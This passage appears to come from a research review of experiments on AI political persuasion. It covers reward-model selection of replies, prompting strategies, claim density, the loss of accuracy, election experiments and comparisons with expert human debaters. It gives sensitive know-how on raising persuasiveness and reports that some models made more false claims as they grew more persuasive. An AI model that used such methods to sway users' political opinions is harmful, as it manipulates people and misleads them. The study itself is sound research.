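1. The researchers gathered 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
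3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 different replies to the participant's latest message. In the third experiment it wrote 20.
4. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent only the top-scoring reply to the participant.
5. The participant answered, and the process began again.

This process makes the replies more persuasive by showing participants only the best ones, without changing the persuading model. If the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The actual gain is smaller because real scores are imperfect. It also depends on how much the replies differ, since choosing among 12 nearly identical replies makes little difference.

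Selection raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75). The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which is the 51% improvement in the paper's abstract. This brought it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.5 points in the same experiment. Commercial models gained much less, an average of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) on a starting effect of 9.8, or about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were already more consistent, which left the reward model less to choose from.

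Kobi Hackenburg, one of the lead authors, stressed in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that fine-tuning could make small models as persuasive as massive proprietary systems. The experiment supports a narrower claim, since fine-tuning alone took the small Llama model only to 6.7 points. The model that matched GPT-4o had a version of GPT-4o choosing its reply at every turn, which a person could not run on a laptop. A smaller reward model might work nearly as well, but the trial did not test one. Copying the method would also require tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are harder to obtain than the small model.

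Selecting replies with a reward model could also increase persuasion more than it did in this trial. All the candidate replies in a conversation used the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not switch from storytelling to statistics when a participant seemed likely to respond better to statistics.

### Instructions

Changing the instructions takes almost no effort, and it had a larger effect on commercial models than the reward model did. The table compares seven strategies with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Its last two columns come from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

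| Instruction to the model | Difference from basic, all experiments (points) | Difference from basic, third experiment (points) | Checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
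| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given the basic instruction. This difference, which has an interval from 1.84 to 2.75 points, is the 27% improvement reported in the abstract.

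The two worst strategies come from research on persuasion between people. Campaigners who knock on doors have had some success with deep canvassing, which means listening at length before they argue. It may work less well for a chatbot because people don't believe a machine is really listening. The conversations were also short, and a model that uses several of its turns to ask questions has fewer left to argue its case.

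### Personal information

The researchers gave models personal information in three ways. In the simplest, the model saw the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers fine-tuned either the persuading model or the reward model with these details plus nine more, including age, gender, political party and trust in AI.

On average, personal information added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. The gain was less than one point for every method. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no significant advantage for tailored messages from GPT-4. Sample size may explain the difference. With the illustrative standard deviation of 18 points used earlier, detecting a 0.43-point difference requires about 27,000 people per group,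 and few other experiments come close.

Every model could respond to what the participant wrote, with or without a profile. The experiment measured only what the profile added, which was little, so it doesn't show that tailoring is useless in conversation. The result is somewhat reassuring if the fear is that campaigns will use personal data to find each voter's weak point, at least for the kinds of data the researchers tried.

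### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that models persuade by supplying a lot of information, which would explain most of these results. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation, using GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the transcripts. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

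Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, though with only eight strategies its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect produced by the choice of model, training, strategy and personal information, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

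These figures do not establish that making more claims causes persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned strategies, not the number of claims. The strategies therefore caused the differences in opinion between the groups, but a model told to use facts and evidence may also write longer replies, sound more expert and spend less time on pleasantries. Any of these could persuade people, and the number of claims would rise at the same time.

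Some of the trial's results don't fit the explanation well. Selection by the reward model increased the Llama models' claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the number of claims. In the third experiment, models instructed to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as models given the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive.

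Differences in persuasiveness between models are also hard to explain by the number of claims they make. When told to use facts and evidence, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved it by 15.5.

As a second measure, the researchers asked participants how much they felt they had learned. Their answers correlated with persuasion at about 0.9 across strategies. This makes it less of a worry that GPT-4o counts claims in some peculiar way. But people may say they learned a lot because they found the argument convincing, so the correlation does little to show which came first.

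The conspiracy experiments give another reason to doubt this account. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, it made nearly as many claims as before but became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The content of the claims evidently matters as well as their number. The evidence supports a modest version of the account, in which telling a model to argue from evidence makes it more persuasive, and more claims are a common sign of that. Researchers could test the stronger version by randomly varying the number of claims while holding length, tone and subject constant. Until someone does, claim counts are a doubtful substitute for human trials, particularly for comparing models.

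### The loss of accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web access rated every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy often fell when persuasion rose. The following table shows what happened in the third experiment when models received the instruction to use facts and evidence:

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, facts and evidence | Persuasive effect, other instructions (points) | Persuasive effect, facts and evidence (points) |
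|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% | 84% | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% | 9.0 | 11.8 |

When instructed to present high-quality evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, compared with nine without the instruction. True and false claims both increased, but false claims increased proportionally more, from roughly two per conversation to ten. The model was not told to make things up, but it may have run out of facts it could state reliably and continued making claims.

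However, greater persuasion does not always come with lower accuracy. Among the open models that received identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Selection by the reward model cut the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, but did not detectably change the commercial models' accuracy. It made the commercial models slightly more persuasive in the third experiment. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models' claims 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing the models' persuasiveness.

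The accuracy ratings carry some uncertainty despite the large number of claims. They had a correlation of 0.84 with human fact-checkers' ratings, but the sample for that check came entirely from conversations with the older GPT-4o and was chosen to cover the whole range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation. The check did not test how well the system rated claims from Grok-3 or GPT-4.5 when they were producing dozens of them. Average accuracy also shifted between experiments, so comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the absolute percentages. Without the facts-and-evidence instruction, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second experiment and 82% in the third, on the same list of issues.

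False claims may be a by-product of making many claims, or they may help to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. They told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive; its estimated effect was 0.73 points lower. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested the effect of lying. They also found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. This comparison is more informative, though again the researchers had not assigned the number of false claims at random.

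### Combining the methods

The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best model, training, instruction and use of personal information. They used one part of the data to predict which conditions would be most persuasive and a different part to measure their effect, because the highest score among many conditions is usually inflated by chance.

The 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all the conversations in this analysis. The effect was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the position. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. A test meant to show what a determined user could do after release would miss much of this effect if it used only a basic instruction and an unmodified model.

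The estimate applies to people who agreed to take part in a paid study and had little else competing for their attention for nine minutes. The participants were not a representative sample of the British public, but weighting the scale analysis by age, sex and education barely changed its results. Limited attention is a more serious problem. Hackenburg and colleagues call it perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion, because people may be least likely to choose the long, information-heavy conversations that worked best. The institute has noted that people increasingly research political issues with AI, but most of them use an assistant that has not been instructed to change their minds. The trial did not measure how much such conversations change people's views.

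## Voter experiments and comparisons between companies' models

The 19-model trial used conversations about policies. A preference between two presidential candidates should be harder to change, because most voters have already heard a lot about both. Studies of campaign advertising have generally found very small effects on such preferences. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could have larger effects.

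### Three elections and a ballot measure

The researchers ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a single scale, which in the American version ran from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. They also named the policy issue that mattered most to them or, for about half of the Americans, the personal quality they most wanted in a president. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. The conversation lasted three rounds, which took about eight minutes in the American experiment.

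| Election | Participants | Models | Gap between the two chatbots' groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | GPT-4o combined with Perplexity's web-connected model | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | GPT and DeepSeek models | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

The figures for Canada and Poland come from conversations with the standard instructions. Other participants in those countries talked to chatbots with altered instructions.

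None of the three election experiments had a neutral control group. The American figure is the difference in opinion between people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and people who talked to the pro-Harris one. If the two were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about 1.4 points. In Canada, the chatbot for Liberal leader Mark Carney shifted preferences by 4.6 points from their starting level, and the one for Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre shifted them by 5.2. These effects are smaller than the 8-to-12-point shifts that leading models produced on policy issues in the 19-model trial, which did have a control group.

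The researchers suggest that the American effect was smaller because people already knew a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The Massachusetts experiment fits this explanation, since few people hear much about psychedelics policy. Of its 501 participants, 193 had no strong view. Among these, people whose chatbot favoured legalisation finished 22.7 points more supportive than those whose chatbot opposed it (17.0 to 28.5). This experiment did include a control group for people with strong views. Compared with that group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it.

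### Voting intentions and the follow-up

In the American experiment, each chatbot also had instructions to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. The encouragement had a small effect. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot put their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one, and the equivalent difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Neither chatbot detectably discouraged the other side. At least half of the participants had put their chance of voting at 100% beforehand, so theirs could not rise.

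A small shift on a slider might not change anyone's vote, so the researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 3.1 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump chatbot, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 2.2 points. The American analysis of vote choice was not preregistered. In Canada, the corresponding gains were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. In the first round of the Polish election, they were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

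About six weeks later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that slightly more than a third of the original effect remained, a figure they derived indirectly from how strongly each person's immediate change predicted their later change. For candidate preference, each point of immediate change was associated with 0.34 points of change at the follow-up.

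This method can overstate how much persuasion lasted. The second and third ratings are both imperfect measures of the same opinion, so one would help predict the other even if the chatbot had changed nothing. Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the gap remained, or about 0.75 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The gain in Harris's vote share was still 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5), while the gain in Trump's had disappeared. The experiment was too small to determine how much of this modest effect lasted.

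### Accuracy of the two sides' chatbots

An AI model from Perplexity with web access rated the chatbots' statements for accuracy from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The chatbots for the right-leaning candidates also scored lower in Canada, by 4.7 points, and in Poland, by 6.3. When the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to a sample of the American participants, the pro-Trump replies again scored lower.

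To check whether the fact-checking model was biased, the researchers asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to judge its assessments of 80 statements. On average, they agreed with every assessment. But the scores depended on more than whether a statement was true. One pro-Trump message scored 25 because it credited his policies with economic growth that had begun under Barack Obama. A pro-Harris message praising her openness scored 0, largely for being subjective and one-sided. The 22.5-point gap therefore reflects both factual errors and slanted argument, and doesn't measure the difference in the share of false claims.

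Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who refereed the paper, warned in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are told to be truthful. The pro-Trump chatbot's inaccuracy gave it no visible advantage, as it was no more persuasive than its rival. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," co-author David Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

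### The referees' objections

The journal published the referees' reports and the authors' replies under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The first version covered only the American experiments. One referee objected that it tested too few models and relied on correlations to explain why the chatbots persuaded people. In response, the researchers added the Canadian and Polish experiments, which assigned models at random and removed particular techniques from the chatbots' instructions.

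The differences in persuasiveness between models were not significant, but the comparisons were imprecise. In Poland, the gap between the two sides was 3.7 points larger with DeepSeek than with GPT (interval −2.5 to 10.0). The experiments could easily have missed a difference of several points in either country.

Banning facts and evidence had a clearer effect, reducing the gap between the two sides from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In the Polish experiment, telling the chatbot not to tailor its arguments to the participant made no significant difference. These results changed the paper's main explanation from personalisation to facts, which is consistent with the claim-density account from the 19-model trial.

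Another referee doubted that the ban had removed only facts. The instructions also forbade rationality and critical thinking, which the referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The published supplement includes examples of what the chatbot wrote, and the referee accepted the final version, but the experiment still can't separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of a general loss of quality.

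A referee also asked the researchers to correct their results for the large number of outcomes they had tested. The researchers first replied that each experiment had only one or two main outcomes. When the referee repeated the request, they added the correction, and their main conclusions did not change.

The researchers also conceded that people who join a study and agree to chat with an AI may be easier to persuade than people who would avoid one, and that a campaign would have great difficulty getting voters who oppose its candidate to start such a conversation. They acknowledged, too, that the experiments didn't measure actual votes. The team had told American participants the study's purpose before election day to avoid influencing the result.

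It is unclear how much participants knew about the chatbot's purpose while talking to it. Nature Asia reported that they knew it would try to persuade them, but according to the methods text quoted in the peer-review file, the researchers told them that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. What participants knew could matter a great deal, since showing people a chatbot's persuasive instructions roughly halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

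### Chatbots compared with campaign videos

To compare their chatbots with campaign advertising, Lin and colleagues had to rely on advertising effects measured in earlier studies, which had different participants and settings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) included a campaign video in the experiment itself. The three Yale University researchers ran two studies with 19,145 participants and seven models.

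The first study, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Some talked with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. On immigration, the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the same side, and a control group watched a video unrelated to politics.

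On average, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points (about 18.5 to 22.1), and the video raised it by 13.5 (11.0 to 16.0). The researchers had reduced a five-point agreement scale to two values, 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference. These percentage-point changes are not comparable with average movements on a 0 to 100 slider, because someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts fully here but might move a slider only slightly.

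On the second issue, the chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and increased opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their earlier study, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the estimate for the advertisement fell to 5.9 points. The adjustment roughly doubled the chatbots' lead, which makes this comparison weaker than the one on immigration.

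Even in the immigration comparison, the chatbots and the video were not closely matched. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while the video, at a minute or less, had room for about 75 to 150 at an ordinary speaking pace. The chatbot could also answer objections, and participants had to keep typing, which probably held their attention. The video still had two thirds of the chatbots' effect.

Campaigns would also need to know how many people each method reaches and at what cost. A video can play before something people already want to watch, whereas people have to agree to talk with a chatbot for several minutes. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so their studies can't show whether the chatbots' advantage lasted. In the 19-model trial, the first conversation's advantage over a short written message had almost disappeared after a month.

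### The ranking of models and the effect of instructions

The second study, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and tested newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside Grok 4. It used the same two issues, but each chatbot now argued against whatever position the participant held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds, with an average effect of 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 followed with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. In the first study, Claude had also come first on both issues, while Grok had come last on immigration but slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

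The chatbots agreed to persuade in every conversation but one, so refusals don't explain the ranking. The instructions mattered more. In each study, half of the chatbots were simply told to persuade, and the others were told to rely on information. In the first study, the instruction to rely on information was word for word the one that had worked best in the 19-model trial.

| Model | Plain instruction (percentage points) | Information instruction (percentage points) |
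|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| **Second study** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information instruction appeared to help Claude and Grok, but the gains were small and imprecisely estimated, at less than one point each in the first study. The losses for OpenAI's models were larger. In the second study, GPT-5 ranked first with the plain instruction, last with the information instruction, and second when the two were averaged.

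This conflicts with the 19-model trial, in which the same kind of instruction made OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about five points more persuasive. The two studies tested different models in different countries and measured opinion differently. Chen and colleagues also used only two issues, both of which Americans have debated for years, while the British trial used hundreds. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, so adding facts may not make every model more persuasive.

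To look for other explanations, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using sources and numbers had almost no association with changes in opinion. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain instruction. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causes, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action once someone has already been persuaded.

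### Judging influence by deliberative polls

DeliberationBench, the study by Hewitt and colleagues, tries to separate beneficial from harmful influence without deciding which political opinions are correct. Its models acted as discussion partners instead of arguing for one side.

The standard comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey. The change in average opinion is meant to show how the public's views would change if people had time and good information.

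Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and the design of chatbots. The 4,088 participants rated a group of related proposals, discussed the topic with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change with the change after deliberation in the original poll. If deliberation had made people more favourable to a proposal, a similar change after talking with a model would be a good result for the model.

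The two sets of changes were positively correlated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Participants who had chatted about travel showed no such pattern. However, the polls had brought Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions closer by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and conversations with the models did not. The researchers suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than other citizens do, but they did not test this.

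One objection is that the benchmark compares results, while a deliberative poll's authority comes from its procedure. A chatbot that invented statistics could shift average opinion in the same direction as a careful discussion and receive the same score. A chatbot with better or more recent information than the original briefing might score badly for correcting it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes can come from different processes. They present the benchmark as a first signal, advise against training models to match it, and recommend investigating each large disagreement individually.

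### What the comparisons add and how precise they are

A model's result depends heavily on the subject and the audience. Lin and colleagues found a gap of about three points in the United States and ten in Canada. In Chen and colleagues' second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 percentage points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. That difference is about twice the 6.9-point gap between the study's highest and lowest models. A company that tested only its new model would struggle to tell whether the score reflected the model or the issues. Testing an older model or a competitor's in the same experiment would give it a reference point.

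The evidence that Claude was more persuasive than Grok is fairly good. The gap was about 3.4 percentage points averaged over both issues in the first study (interval roughly 1 to 6), and 6.0 points on the minimum wage in the second (2 to 10). These intervals are rough calculations from the published standard errors, and they are slightly too wide because both models were compared with the same control group.

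Claude's lead over the runner-up is less certain. It was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 1.7 points in the first study (−0.8 to 4.2), and ahead of GPT-5 by 2.2 points on the minimum wage in the second (−1.7 to 6.1). It is largely unclear whether GPT or Gemini ranks higher. DeliberationBench's groups were too small to detect gaps of this size.

The rankings also apply to particular models and instructions, so they are poor guides to whole companies. Google's entry in the first study, for example, came from its lighter and cheaper Flash range. GPT-5 moved from first place to last without any change to the model, so a test with only one set of instructions could have ranked it first or last.

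## AI against expert human persuaders

The experiments described so far compared chatbots with neutral conversations, written messages, videos or one another. None tested whether a chatbot persuades better than a person arguing the same case. Campaigns, charities and fraudsters already employ people to persuade. An AI that matched those people would make persuasion cheaper, while one that clearly outperformed them could also persuade people whom no hired persuader can.

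### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could persuade others. (Earlier versions of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) They recruited 1,242 people from Prolific. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while the others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude, without knowing which. Software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

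Quiz takers followed Claude on 67.5% of questions and human persuaders on 59.9%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). Both kinds of persuader affected how much people earned. People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude.

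Other results were less favourable to AI. In a follow-up, people did not follow DeepSeek v3 significantly more often than the human persuaders from the first study, although it was better at misleading them. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first quiz question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed it on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6%. A similar experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference.

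The experiment did not test AI against skilled persuaders. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no training, selection or preparation, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Few people have firm views on the quiz questions, so the results are also weak evidence about political opinions.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues filled both gaps with their study of expert persuaders, which they released in June 2026 and later revised. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Software matched each participant with a human persuader, a persuasive AI or a neutral chatbot, and participants didn't know whether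 their partner was human. The researchers instructed the persuasive AI to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 19-model trial.

The researchers tried to give the human side every advantage they could. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers had 9,475 conversations. They invited the most persuasive tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, and every other group used the same ones. The third experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

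| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours' paid research; 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
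| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Payment for each conversation depended on how persuasive someone was relative to the AI, so tournament winners and debaters had a reason to try hard every time. Tournament winners moved opinion about 50% more than random laypeople did, but even the debaters fell well short of the AI, which moved opinion by about 12.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

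AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who knew little about the subject. It was also larger among people who initially disagreed, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

An average can hide exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 4.0 points below the AI's. These estimates are rough, because a debater in the first experiment had only about 18 conversations. With the 18-point standard deviation used earlier, that gives a standard error of about four points. The statistical model allows for this by pulling extreme scores towards the group average, which makes it less likely that anyone will appear to beat the AI. Without this adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI, but about 16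 would have done so by chance if all of them had been equally persuasive. People who can match these models in typed conversation are probably rare, though the experiments can't rule out a few.

The headline AI results average across Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, so they don't show that each model would beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. A company deciding whether to release a model would need that model's own result. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, names the two Claude models as the strongest persuaders. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes them, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, and Claude models had the highest average effects in the Yale experiments.

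### Coaching the debaters

In chess and other board games, people have improved by studying the programs that beat them. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment to see whether the same would happen with persuasion. In two four-hour sessions, they used a coaching tool that let them:

- talk to the AI and read its instructions;
- reread their own conversations and see how far each had moved the other person;
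- choose any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

They argued for the same proposals again, with the same incentives. They wrote 19% more words per message and made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but the AI in the second experiment still moved it 4.1 points more (2.5 to 5.7).

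Eight hours of coaching was short for debaters with an average of nearly nine years of competitive experience, and longer training might achieve more. The experiment also had no comparison group of uncoached returning debaters, so some of the one-point gain, if it was real, may have come from practice, since the debaters had already argued for the same proposals about 20 times.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

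The debaters could hardly match the length and speed of the AI's replies. In the first experiment, their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began in under a second. The second experiment therefore included a constrained AI, which had to write about 51 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before replying.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not reliably follow instructions about length. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers corrected this by giving each model a new target every day:

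target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. This matches the average length, but individual messages could still be much longer or shorter.

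The constraint removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI moved opinion 4.2 points more than the constrained AI (2.8 to 5.5). Conversations with the two versions had about the same number of turns, so longer conversations do not explain this difference.

Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the constraint must have caused the difference. The researchers limited the length and speed of replies together, so it is unclear which mattered more. People who waited a minute and a half for each short reply may have lost interest. Participants rated the constrained AI 6.4 points lower for enjoyment and 6.8 points lower for making them feel understood. The largest drops, about 11.8 points each, were in ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned. This suggests that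 the loss of content mattered more than the loss of rapport, but the ratings are people's impressions after the event.

Hackenburg and colleagues justify testing typed conversation partly by noting that American campaigns send billions of text messages and that volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters by text. People usually keep text messages short, and the result suggests that an AI that had to do the same might persuade no better per conversation than a well-prepared person. It could still hold thousands of conversations at once, so its main advantage would be cost.

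### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

The UK AI Security Institute's trial of 19 models suggested that AI is more persuasive when it makes more checkable claims, and these results are relevant to that explanation. Unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and constrained AI about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Using the logarithm means that each doubling counts equally, whether from 5 claims to 10 or from 20 to 40.

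Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI had an advantage over people who made the same number of claims. When they excluded constrained AI, AI's estimated advantage was only 0.9 points and not statistically significant. They conclude that the density of facts may explain much of AI's lead.

This is stronger support than the earlier trial offered, because the researchers deliberately changed how much the AI could say. But they didn't vary the number of claims alone. The constraint cut the AI's output from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to about 330, a larger proportional drop than in the number of claims. Longer replies leave room for more explanation, examples and answers to objections, as well as more facts. The comparison at equal numbers of claims also relies heavily on the statistical model, since human persuaders rarely make close to 37 claims in a typed conversation.

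The number of claims alone can't easily explain why constrained AI and the coached debaters tied. The reported increase of about 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, compared with 12 for constrained AI. Going from 37 claims to 12 went along with a loss of 4.2 points. Going from 12 to fewer than five is nearly as large a drop on the logarithmic scale, so if only the number of claims mattered, the debaters should have finished three or four points behind. They tied instead, even though their conversations were shorter (4.7 turns against 6.4). When the researchers included constrained AI in their comparison at equal numbers of claims, the estimate moved to 1.4 points in the humans' favour (−0.1 to 3.0).

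People may therefore persuade more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better claims or tailoring them more closely to what the other person has said. Extra claims may also add little when the AI has to fit them into 51 words. Someone predicting the result from the number of claims would have wrongly expected constrained AI to beat the debaters.

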